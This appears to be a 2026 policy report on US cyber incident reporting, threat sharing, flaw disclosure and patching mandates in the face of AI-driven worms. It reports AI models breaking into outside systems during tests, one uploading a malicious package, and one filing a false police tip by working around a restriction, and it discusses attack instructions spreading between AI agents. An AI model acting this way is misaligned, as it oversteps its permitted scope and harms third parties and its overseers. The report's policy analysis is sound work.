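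At the federal level, reporting by developers has been voluntary. The Secure A.I. Act, a 2024 Senate bill, would have had NIST and CISA track AI security incidents that companies chose to report, but it died at the end of that Congress. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, argues that voluntary sharing will probably be insufficient as companies come to have more to lose from being open. It recommends that Congress protect whistleblowers at AI companies and that officials prepare a plan for compulsory sharing in case the voluntary system fails. The plan is a sensible precaution, but the events of 2026 suggest that officials should not wait long before using it.

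### Would these laws have caught the incidents of 2026?

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed the four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where other people could have installed it. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that they were not. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) reported similar admissions from Meta and Google.

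In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) includes this case among others in which models took unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

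| Incident | SB 53 | RAISE Act, had it been in force | CIRCIA, as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's four break-ins | Probably not | Probably not | Perhaps, by the companies Claude entered |
| Meta's and Google's break-ins | Probably not | Probably not | Perhaps, by the companies the models entered |
| False tip to the police | No | No | No |

None of the published accounts describes a death, an injury or damage on a catastrophic scale, so only the deception category in the state laws could apply. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. The episodes in which models worked around restrictions come closer to qualifying, but evading a restriction is not the same as deceiving the developer, and the laws also require evidence of greater catastrophic risk. Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, so it may not meet the laws' threshold for computing power.

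CIRCIA would work no better, because it puts the duty to report on the victim of an attack. A covered company that noticed a model had broken in and caused substantial harm would have to report it, but Anthropic, Meta and Google would have no duty to report what their models had done to others. Philadelphia is large enough to be covered, but it would not have to report a junk message on a tip line, because that is not a substantial attack. The SEC's rule would probably not apply either, since it concerns threats to a public company's own systems and data.

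To their credit, the companies disclosed these incidents anyway. But a voluntary system lets a company decide what to disclose and when, and a rival that says nothing looks safer. The bill that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 had a broader trigger for reporting. It covered a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if the episode showed an increased risk of serious harm. That wording might have covered the break-ins, although lawyers could have disputed whether a botched test showed such a risk.

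A narrower trigger would be easier to apply. The law could require developers to report whenever one of their models gains access to an outside system without its owner's permission, or copies itself or other self-spreading code onto one, whether or not anyone suffers harm. The report should go to CISA and to the owner of the affected system, who can best check for damage. Neither state law requires the developer to tell the owner. A 15-day deadline is hard to defend for self-spreading code, given that the Toronto worm could grow a thousandfold in that time. New York's 72-hour deadline is better, and a one-paragraph notice within 24 hours would be better still.

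A reporting deadline alone would not have fixed the Philadelphia case. California's deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, so a developer that takes two months to notice one can still report on time. A reporting duty for developers will work only if they must also keep records of what their models do on outside systems and review those records promptly.

### The price of reporting

CISA estimated in 2024 that its proposed rule would cost $2.6 billion over 11 years, of which industry would pay $1.4 billion and the federal government the rest. Industry's share averages about $4,400 for each of the 316,244 covered organisations over the whole period. The largest part is the cost of reading and understanding the rule, followed by storing records and then filling in reports. Much of the money would therefore be spent by organisations that never have an attack to report. Shortening the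 rule and making it clearer who is covered could save more than shortening the reporting form.

Reducing damage from worms alone would barely justify the cost of reporting. The estimates discussed earlier put the yearly chance of a major worm at roughly 4 to 13 per cent. If one cost $10 billion, the expected loss would be $0.4 billion to $1.3 billion a year. Reporting would have to prevent between a fifth and three-fifths of that loss to cover its annual cost of about $245 million. The case for CIRCIA therefore depends mainly on everyday attacks, though earlier warning of a worm is also valuable.

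Industry's other main objection is that CISA would receive more reports than it could handle. Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, a reprint of a Wiley alert, lists complaints that the proposal covered too many companies, would produce too many low-impact reports, and required sensitive information from victims. CISA expected 210,525 reports over its 11-year period. If they all came between 2026 and 2033, an agency that has lost a third of its staff would receive about 72 a day, most of them not urgent.

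Raising the reporting threshold would reduce the number of reports, but it could also remove the early, minor-looking ones that reveal a worm before it does damage. It would be better to keep a high threshold for full reports and add a low one for very short notices of anything that appears to be copying itself. Software could compare these notices within minutes, and most organisations would never need to send one.

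Reporting in stages would also help the people dealing with the attack, who spend the first hours disconnecting machines and restoring backups. Every question from the government takes someone away from that work. The European Union's main cybersecurity law, NIS2, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72, and a final report about a month later. CIRCIA already allows victims to add information as they learn more. It also lets an outside firm file on a victim's behalf, so a supplier whose breach exposed hundreds of customers could report for those that authorised it. A single form accepted by every federal agency would save more effort than any of these measures, but the agencies would first have to agree on what counts as an incident.

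Fear of lawsuits is harder to remove. CIRCIA's protections should reassure most victims, but a developer that reports a break-in by its model may be admitting to something the affected company could sue over. In aviation, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, though not for crimes or accidents. A similar safe harbour could spare AI developers regulatory penalties for accidents they report within the deadline, while leaving victims free to claim compensation. It should exclude developers that ignored earlier warnings of the same problem, since otherwise a company could keep running careless tests and avoid penalties by reporting each accident.

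## How should companies and government share information about threats and flaws?

Companies and agencies exchange warnings about attacks in progress, software flaws and attempts to misuse AI models, mostly voluntarily and often before anyone has an incident to report. Public warnings can be slow. Criminals were using the ARTEX toolkit by August 2026, but Google, the FBI and CISA did not warn the public until late October and November. Some companies may have received private warnings sooner. The illustrative home-device worm could reach a million machines during a delay that long.

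### Why fixed signatures help less

Much of the information defenders share is in the form of signatures, fixed traces that identify a known attack. A typical signature is a file's fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents. If a worm's code stays the same, a fingerprint from one captured copy lets everyone else's security software recognise the others. But an AI worm's attack code may differ between victims, so a fingerprint from one victim may not match anything on the next.

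| What is shared | Example | Use against a fixed worm | Use against an AI worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | File fingerprints, web addresses the worm contacts | High, since every copy matches | Low for the attack code, higher for parts that stay the same |
| Behaviour patterns | A printer that starts trying passwords on its neighbours | Useful | Probably the most useful, with more false alarms |
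| Software flaws | An unpatched flaw and a way to block it | Can close the only way in | Closes one way in among several |
| Model misuse | How a customer got a model to write an exploit | Can give warning before release | Also helps if the worm calls a remote model |

Behaviour is harder for a worm to vary, because it still has to find machines, break in and copy itself. It is also harder to describe precisely. On a network of 100,000 machines, a rule that wrongly flags one machine in a thousand each day produces 100 false alarms, and staff soon stop reading them. A useful warning therefore has to include a description of normal activity and the rule's false alarm rate.

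An AI worm may carry its own model, a large component that need not change. Every downloaded copy of an open-weight model has the same parameters, so defenders could share fingerprints of popular models and check for them on machines with no reason to run one. This is an easy extra check at best, because many people run these models legitimately and a small alteration would change the fingerprint.

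Instructions that spread between AI agents are hard to share safely because the text itself is the attack. If a company circulates the exact wording in a warning, another company's AI agent may read the instructions and follow them. R Street Institute's *R Street highlights potential CISA role in managing 'agentic' AI deployment risks* describes a proposal for CISA to expand information-sharing forums to cover AI agents, using anonymised incident reports and test results. These reports could explain how an attack worked and keep the exact wording in a sealed attachment for people who need it.

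### The 2015 information-sharing act

Company lawyers once had reasons to advise against sharing threat information. Passing on network data might break privacy laws, cooperation between competitors might look like collusion, and documents given to the government might become public. The 2015 information-sharing act addressed all three concerns. It lets private companies monitor their own networks, and those of customers who consent, and share threat information for security purposes despite other laws that might forbid it. The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to promptly dismiss lawsuits over monitoring or sharing that followed the act's rules.

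The act also exempts this cooperation from antitrust law and shields what companies share from federal and state disclosure laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025). Companies keep trade-secret protection for what they share, and regulators cannot use that information to punish their lawful activities. The act does not require anyone to share information or act on a warning.

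A company that sends threat data to the government generally gets the act's liability protection only if it uses the channel run by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The president may open a second channel at another agency, but the act rules out the Defense Department, including the NSA. The June 2026 order gave Treasury and the NSA leading roles in handling AI-found flaws and dangerous models. A developer that reports directly to either agency may therefore have less protection than one that reports through DHS, and the administration should settle the question before an emergency.

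The act defines threat information broadly enough to include attack methods and suspicious patterns of activity as well as signatures, so most warnings about an AI worm would probably qualify. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the act does not specifically address AI, or explicitly cover devices such as home routers that connect one network to another. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat data. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he could make a good argument that the existing wording covers much of what AI requires. He would still add terms such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

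#### Two lapses and a series of extensions

The act's ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. The funding law that ended that autumn's government shutdown revived it until 30 January 2026, when it lapsed again. Later measures extended it to the end of September and then to 11 December. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) says experts consulted by GAO want a long-term renewal. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that House leaders introduced a spending bill on 8 December that would extend the act to 19 March 2027.

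Few people in Washington oppose the act itself. The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multi-year renewal, and a House committee voted unanimously for one lasting until 2035. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries also want this, and have asked Congress to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has blocked the renewal. He wants an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of confusing the act with the agency CISA, whose contacts with those companies angered Paul.

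The act concerns technical threat data and gives officials no power over what people post, so Congress could consider Paul's amendment separately, on its own merits. The block on renewing the act may end in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate. Maggie Hassan, who is expected to lead the committee, has co-sponsored a ten-year extension.

The damage so far looks modest. The Congressional Research Service warned in November 2025 that without the act, companies might share less and the market for outside security services might collapse. Almost a year later, Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. This is weak evidence about the effects of a permanent expiry, because the act was in force for most of the year and companies could expect Congress to revive it. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (CNAS, 2026) argues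 that Congress should update the act for AI when renewing it. It would be more practical to follow Daniel's suggestion and renew the present text for a few years first, then negotiate the changes without a deadline every few months.

#### Privacy

Privacy was the main objection to the act in 2015. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. The Congressional Research Service reports that recent audits found no personal information shared in violation of the act, and GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) says the seven agencies responsible adopted the required safeguards. This record is reassuring, but it mainly reflects the sharing of technical data such as web addresses.

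AI developers hold their users' conversations, which are more sensitive. A request for help with an exploit might come from a criminal or from a tester hired to find weaknesses, and the developer often can't tell which. It would be safer for developers to routinely share the attack method, with names and transcripts removed, and to reveal a user's identity only under a court order or in an emergency.

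### Sharing centres and CISA's automated exchange

Since the late 1990s, industries have run their own information sharing and analysis centres. A bank that spots a new attack tells the financial centre, whose analysts can remove the bank's name and warn the other members. Companies often find this easier than going to the government, and the analysts know which systems their members use. The centre for state and local governments lost its federal funding in September 2025 and now relies on membership fees. Towns that cannot afford the fees are also likely to have old, neglected machines, which makes them more vulnerable to the attacks they would have been warned about.

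CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing programme, launched in 2016, sends threat data directly between computers. A participant signs an agreement and sets up a server that receives the data and can pass it straight to security equipment. This is much faster than incident reporting, which can take days. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) shows that organisations have used the programme unevenly.

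| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Items shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

Sharing collapsed after 2020 largely because one federal participant, which had supplied about nine million items, stopped contributing. It recovered in 2024 largely because of one security company, which supplied 89 per cent of the public collection and 83 per cent of the federal one. If that company left, the total number of items could fall by about four-fifths.

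The auditors blamed inadequate outreach by CISA. Data quality may be another reason, since an earlier audit by the DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found that CISA had made limited progress in improving it. Participants interviewed for the 2025 audit called the exchange useful, but only ten of the 135 organisations that the auditors approached gave any feedback. Running the exchange costs about $1 million a month, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant. Whether that is good value depends on how many participants use the data and how many machines they protect with it.

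The figures are also consistent with a free-rider problem. A company that shares a warning pays for the work and the legal review, while most of the benefit goes to others, including competitors that share nothing. Congress could make sharing compulsory, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that it could limit the duty to firms that already gather threat data, such as security companies and cloud providers. This is better than a duty on every company because those firms see many networks at once. But security companies sell this information, and they would have less reason to collect it if they had to give it all away. A duty to share only signs of self-spreading code would not affect most of their business.

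The number of members in an exchange matters less than the number of machines they protect. In the illustrative case, each infected home device infects 7.9 others. If the exchange led to automatic blocking for a fifth of vulnerable devices, that number would fall to 6.3, and the worm would still spread. Households will not join an exchange, but their internet providers could, and one large provider can block known malicious addresses for millions of homes. CISA should recruit those providers before it tries to increase total membership.

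The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for a new centre for sharing information about AI threats, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Egan and colleagues recommend that it include representatives of the AI industry. Without them, the centre would hear from victims but know little about how attackers had used a model. The new centre should send its warnings through the existing sharing centres, since a small hospital is unlikely to monitor another feed.

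In October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure and civil society groups. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA had no visible role in the project. It makes little sense to leave out the agency that runs the threat exchange and works with most infrastructure operators.

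### What AI developers tell the government

AI developers can see who asked a hosted model for help with an attack, how they got around its refusals and what an unreleased model can do. They share some of this voluntarily. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in 2025 to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities, and several developers let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models. Anthropic has also committed to giving federal officials advance access to its threat intelligence, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

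Egan and colleagues doubt voluntary sharing because openness has drawbacks for developers. Those drawbacks are greatest just before a release, when a developer that reports a dangerous ability may invite a delay to its product while a rival that stays quiet can release on time. Officials also have few technical experts and may not know what to ask for. Politics can interfere too. In its coverage of Gold Eagle's launch, CPO Magazine reported that Anthropic was still on a federal blacklist, even though the NSA and CISA were reportedly using its Mythos model to search government code for weaknesses. Anthropic has kept sharing information despite this, but a voluntary system can't ensure that another company would do the same.

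The strongest evidence for voluntary sharing is that OpenAI and Anthropic told the government about weaknesses their models had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves where it came from. This became public in early December 2026. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that the companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026) relayed a report that the NSA wanted them to pause this research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, but the companies' statement announced no pause.

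Secrecy is easier to justify for a cryptographic flaw than for an ordinary one, because replacing a cryptographic method can take years and involve thousands of products. Cryptographic flaws can also help worms spread. The spying program Flame, discovered in 2012, spread inside networks by exploiting an outdated cryptographic method to pass itself off as a Microsoft update. An attacker who could forge updates could break into systems through patching, the usual remedy for flaws.

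Outsiders can't check whether the companies are right about the threat. On 30 November Anthropic had published other results about cryptography meant to resist quantum computers. A panel of specialists assessed them, and the US standards agency, NIST, responded within three days. The withheld findings have had no comparable public scrutiny. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, argues for careful disclosure but against slowing research, since nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. A standing panel of independent experts, sworn to secrecy and with a fixed date for reviewing each restriction, would give the public better grounds for trust than the companies' word.

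If officials draft the backup plan for mandatory sharing that Egan and colleagues recommend, the part on worms could cover only the ways criminals have misused a model, evidence that a model can spread unaided, and thefts of its parameters. Sharing this would not require a developer to reveal its training data or algorithms, the trade secrets it has most reason to protect.

### When AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them

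Researchers who find a flaw normally follow a practice called coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the vendor privately and give it time to write a patch, often 90 days, before they publish. The flaw then gets a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, so that everyone can refer to it the same way. The catalogue added more than 40,000 entries in 2024.

The catalogue of known software flaws depends on a contract between CISA and the non-profit MITRE. In April 2025 that contract came within a day of expiring before CISA extended it for 11 months. The near-lapse showed how much of the world's patching relies on one agency's budget. NIST runs a companion database that adds details such as a flaw's severity and the products affected. It now adds them for only some flaws, which Daniel attributes to cuts in staff and money. Without those details, a busy hospital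 technician has to work out whether a flaw matters, and an AI worm would make many more flaws matter.

AI strains this system further because it speeds up finding flaws more than fixing them. Suppose volunteers who maintain a widely used program receive ten valid reports a week and can fix four, in the order received. The queue grows by six a week, and a report that arrives in week *t* waits about 1.5 × *t* weeks. Any report arriving after the ninth week will miss the 90-day deadline. The researcher must then choose between publishing a flaw that has no patch and keeping it secret while other people's AI models may find it too.

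A longer deadline would only delay that choice. CSIS proposes using AI to write patches as well as find flaws, and asks Congress to fund the open-source projects and small utilities that cannot afford the work. Finders could help by sending a tested patch with each report and checking that nobody has already reported the flaw. It would also help to rank reports by whether a worm could use the flaw. If only two of the ten weekly reports concern such flaws, the volunteers can fix those immediately and let the others wait.

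The White House says Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse, reduces duplicate scanning, checks reported flaws and tells defenders which to fix first. It reportedly relies on a platform from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, the home of the emergency team created after the 1988 worm.

Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said that the government's promises were overblown but that the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to patch first. The clearinghouse cannot order anyone to fix a flaw. SC Media reported that, at the launch, officials had not said which agency would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes.

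Protecting the clearinghouse's data is the most pressing of these questions. A database of confirmed, unpatched flaws would be very valuable to anyone building a worm, and intruders have breached well-defended agencies before. The clearinghouse should pass each flaw to the affected vendor and keep only the data it needs to track the repair, for as short a time as possible.

Publishing a flaw carries a similar risk, since the Toronto worm made use of public advisories. Vendors could hold back technical details for a few weeks after releasing a patch. This would slow attackers less than it once did, because a capable model can compare the old and new versions of a program and work out what changed. Hiding advisories altogether would be worse, since defenders would not know what to fix and attackers could still study the patches.

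### Flaws the government keeps for itself

The government also finds and buys flaws for spying and military operations. It decides which ones to reveal through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published after the 2017 worms. A board drawn from about ten departments and agencies weighs a flaw's value for intelligence against how widely people use the software and how badly an attacker could harm them. The NSA provides the board's secretariat. Some flaws can escape review, for instance when a contractor or foreign partner supplied them under a secrecy agreement.

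The leaked NSA exploit behind WannaCry is the best test of such a system. The agency had reportedly used the exploit for about five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone had probably stolen the exploit. Microsoft released a patch a month before the leak, but this was too late for many owners to install it before the worm struck. If the NSA had disclosed the flaw years earlier, far fewer machines would have been vulnerable in 2017, though some, including those running unsupported versions of Windows, would probably have remained so. The agency would also have lost several years of intelligence, whose value outsiders cannot judge.

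The case for keeping a flaw rests partly on nobody else finding it. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, estimated from one private collection of exploits that outsiders discover about 5.7 per cent of such flaws in a year. If a share r is found each year, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw within n years is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If outsiders find 5.7 per cent of withheld flaws each year, they will find 25 per cent over five years. Other researchers have put the yearly rate at 15 per cent or more, which raises the five-year figure to at least 56 per cent. Nobody has measured the rate since AI models became good at finding flaws, but it has almost certainly risen. If it were ten times the lower estimate, outsiders would find more than half of the withheld flaws before the government's first annual review of its decision to withhold them.

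A yearly review is therefore too slow. The board should by default disclose any flaw that would let code spread between common systems without a user's help, and reconsider any exception every month or two. It should also disclose by default any flaw that agencies find with commercial AI models, because other customers can use the same model to search the same software.

Gold Eagle needs a stricter rule because the NSA has a conflict of interest. If companies suspected that the agency was saving their reports for its own operations, they would stop sending them. The administration should publish a ban on using submitted flaws in attacks and let an inspector general check that agencies obey it.

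## Which cyber defence standards should be mandatory?

Disclosing a flaw stops a worm only if someone then fixes the machines that have it. Outside the federal government and a few industries, American law mostly lets owners decide whether to fix their machines. It requires even less of the companies that make software and devices.

The argument for mandatory standards is that an insecure machine harms people other than its owner. Suppose a worm infects an office computer, costs its owner $2,600 (the Lloyd's figure) and spreads to two similar machines, owned by others, that would otherwise have stayed clean. The first owner bears a third of the damage, and a smaller share if those two machines infect more. Experts at a July 2025 roundtable said that firms spend too little on security because they pay for it themselves while much of the benefit goes to others (Federation of American Scientists,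 *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk*, 2026).

### How familiar defences block a worm

The measures in CISA's November alert on AI hacking toolkits are older than the toolkits. Each one takes away something that a worm needs.

| Measure | What the worm loses | What it can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer machines reachable from the internet | Most direct ways in | Infected laptops, suppliers' software |
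| Patching the riskiest flaws first | Exploits that work on many machines | Unknown flaws, bad settings, stolen logins |
| Phishing-resistant login | Guessed and stolen passwords | Software flaws, accounts used by programs |
| Least privilege (only the access each account needs) | Easy administrator rights | Whatever the hijacked account can reach |
| Network segmentation | Routes to the rest of the network | Machines in the same segment |
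| Logs stored on a separate, protected system | The chance to erase its traces | The time before someone reads them |
| Pre-approved containment | The hours staff spend seeking permission | The time before anyone notices it |

Phishing-resistant login usually relies on a physical key or a code stored on the user's device, so a stolen password is not enough to get in. To detect attacks, CISA suggests looking for bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic. Unusual outgoing traffic could expose an AI worm that queries a model on another machine.

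*CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) describes an alert in which CISA asks organisations to name people who may take tested, pre-approved containment steps during an attack. A night-shift technician could then disconnect the billing system without first waking a director. With a worm as fast as WannaCry, a six-hour wait for permission would allow 32 times as many infections.

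Patching alone is not enough against a worm that, like the Toronto prototype, chooses its attack to suit each machine. If 100 computers all lack a patch and half also have an easily guessed administrator password, installing the patch on every computer would protect only 50. In the illustrative home-device outbreak, protecting half the machines would lower the number of new infections each infected device causes from 7.9 to about 4, so the worm would keep spreading.

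Segmentation helps even when defenders don't know how a worm gets in. For example, a company might have 1,000 vulnerable computers in 20 segments of 50. If each infected segment infects an average of 0.5 others, an outbreak that starts in one segment will reach about two in total, or 100 computers. On an undivided network, it could reach all 1,000. The benefit disappears if the same administrator account works in every segment, so segmentation should be combined with least privilege.

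The alert leaves out offline backups. A mandatory list should include them, because they limit the damage from a worm that gets past the other defences.

### The federal patching directive

The most developed American patching mandate is Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which CISA (2026) issued on 10 June. It replaces directives from 2019 and 2021. The 2021 directive created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have used in practice, and generally gave agencies two weeks to fix newer entries. The new directive ranks flaws more finely. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) sets out four questions:

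1. Is the machine exposed to the public internet?
2. Is the flaw in the catalogue?
3. Can an attacker automate every step of exploiting it?
4. Does it give the attacker total or only partial control?

CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for each numbered flaw, and agencies must answer the first themselves. The 16 possible combinations of answers lead to deadlines ranging from three days to the next major upgrade. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide from a company that sells software for finding flaws, describes the tiers these examples come from.

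| Exposed to the internet | In the catalogue | Automatable | Control gained | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | No | Yes | Total | 3 days |
| No | Yes | No | Partial | 14 days |
| No | No | Yes | Partial | 60 days |
| No | No | No | Partial | Next major upgrade |

Accounts differ on which flaws fall in the top tier. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told reporters that three of the four traits trigger the three-day deadline, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. Tenable says a flaw qualifies if it is listed in the catalogue and gives an attacker total control.

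The check for intruders is valuable because a patch fixes a flaw but does not remove a worm that has already exploited it. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* gives CISA's recommended timetable, which starts when a flaw enters the catalogue. Staff should decide within two hours whether the flaw needs the urgent treatment. Within a day, they should save evidence from memory, install the patch and start containment. They should finish a report on any intrusion by the end of the third day.

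Agencies can meet a three-day deadline only if it applies to few flaws. Tenable reports that in CISA's first analysis, at one large agency, 1 per cent of flaws needed fixing within three days and more than 60 per cent could wait for an upgrade. At that rate, an agency with 100,000 unpatched flaws would have to fix 1,000 of them in three days, which is a lot of work but far more realistic than treating them all as urgent.

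#### Whom it binds

The directive covers civilian agencies' systems, including those that contractors run for them, but not national security systems. Contractors must comply only if their contracts require it. Agencies had to update their policies by 7 August 2026 and must meet the deadlines from 7 December.

The directive also affects cloud providers, through federal purchasing rules. FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, responded to the directive by requiring every certified provider to follow matching rules from 7 December (FedRAMP, 2026). It had planned to let providers wait until January 2028. It will revoke the certification of any provider that still doesn't comply after 7 March 2027. Losing federal customers is a stronger penalty than any that CISA can impose on an agency. The 2021 directive did not penalise agencies that missed its deadlines (SecurityWeek).

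#### Strengths and gaps against a worm

The question about automation is close to asking whether a worm could use the flaw, so the directive puts many of the right flaws first. But AI changes the answer, because an AI worm may be able to exploit unaided a flaw that once needed a skilled person to adapt the attack to each target. FedRAMP has the better rule, which tells providers to assume that exploitation of a flaw can be automated unless they have evidence that it can't. CISA should adopt the same presumption.

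The question about internet exposure makes sense for a first break-in, but a worm already inside a network can attack machines that the internet cannot reach. Those machines often get the longer deadlines. A worm as fast as the Toronto prototype would grow about 650-fold in 14 days if it met no resistance. An agency that uses the longer deadlines therefore also needs good network segmentation.

Critics think the shortest deadline is too demanding. The law firm Wiley, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and notes that the guidance does not cover flaws without a patch. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) also predicts that agencies will struggle with the deadlines and the forensic work. Butera replied that CISA chose three days over 24 hours because agencies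 could meet the longer deadline, and that CISA could help with the forensic work.

The practice has already begun. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on Tuesday 27 October that CISA had given federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Where no patch exists, CISA's November alert sensibly advises taking the machine offline or putting another barrier in front of it. The directive would be clearer if it applied the same three-day deadline to that duty.

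### What binds private operators

Most companies work from voluntary standards. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, last revised in 2024, groups security work under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. It helps a company organise its defences but sets no minimum, so two companies can both use it and have very different security. CISA's voluntary performance goals, first published in 2022, name specific measures, such as changing default passwords, and were written with smaller operators in mind.

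Binding rules exist in some sectors, and they differ in how directly they would hinder a worm.

| Sector | What the rules require |
|---|---|
| High-voltage grid | Protected boundaries around control systems; a patch review every 35 days |
| Major pipelines | Separation of office and control networks, access controls, monitoring, risk-based patching |
| Banks | A security programme that examiners inspect |
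| Hospitals | Safeguards chosen after a risk analysis |
| Defence contractors with sensitive data | 110 security requirements, with outside certification scheduled to expand from November 2026 |
| Water systems serving more than 3,300 people | A risk assessment and an emergency plan, reviewed every five years |

After each review, a grid operator has another 35 days to install the patch or write a plan to reduce the risk. It can therefore take 70 days to act on a patch that a federal agency might have to install in three. Some of the difference is justified, because a faulty update to control equipment could cut off power. But 70 days is longer than the illustrative home-device worm would take to reach a million machines. A better rule would allow the delay for equipment that needs slow testing only if the operator isolates the equipment in the meantime.

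### Do mandates work?

The federal patching rules offer the best comparison of mandatory and voluntary patching, because CISA publishes its catalogue of exploited flaws to everyone but can order only federal civilian agencies to fix them. The security-ratings company Bitsight found in 2024 that those agencies were 56 per cent more likely than other organisations to fix a catalogued flaw by CISA's deadline. Agencies also get free scanning and other help from CISA, so the order may not explain the whole difference.

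Voluntary security advice has worked poorly. Tenable cites Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, which found that organisations had fully fixed only 26 per cent of catalogued flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. The median time for a full fix was 43 days. Voluntary advice also worked poorly in England's health service before the WannaCry attack.

Mandatory standards for pipelines are a less certain success. The Transportation Security Administration's 2021 orders and their 2022 rewrite show that a mandate can be introduced quickly and remain in place after industry responds, but not that it reduces the number of successful attacks. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general called for better tracking and follow-up of the orders, which suggests that officials did not fully know how well companies were complying.

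The water sector shows how legal duties can go unmet when enforcement is weak. A 2018 law required larger water systems to assess their cyber risks. In May 2024, the Environmental Protection Agency reported that more than 70 per cent of the systems it had inspected since the previous September were violating basic parts of that law. Some still used default passwords. The agency's abandoned inspection policy therefore addressed a real problem, but even new powers from Congress would achieve little without inspectors and money.

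Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme suggests that a short list of required controls can be worthwhile. It certifies that an organisation has five basic types of control, and the smallest organisations pay about £320. The British government says that organisations with these controls make 92 per cent fewer insurance claims. The true effect is probably smaller, because careful organisations are more likely to seek certification, but even a fraction of that reduction would be good value for the fee.

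### Costs, paperwork and small operators

A three-day deadline would be harder to meet for a town water utility, whose only technician may be on holiday when the flaw appears, than for a large bank. The utility would have to pay for outside help or risk a penalty for missing a deadline it could not meet. It might then spend its security budget on proving compliance. Experts at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable also said that compliance duties and demands for explainable decisions slow the adoption of defensive AI in regulated industries.

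Mandatory standards should start with inexpensive measures that also protect other people. Taking a pump's control panel off the public internet and replacing default passwords cost little. Keeping a tested offline backup costs more, but most organisations can afford it. These measures should apply to critical infrastructure operators of every size. Segmentation, protected logs and patching deadlines measured in days should apply first to large operators and to the suppliers that manage systems for many small ones, because a single supplier can patch systems for a hundred utilities but can also spread an infection to all of them if it is badly run.

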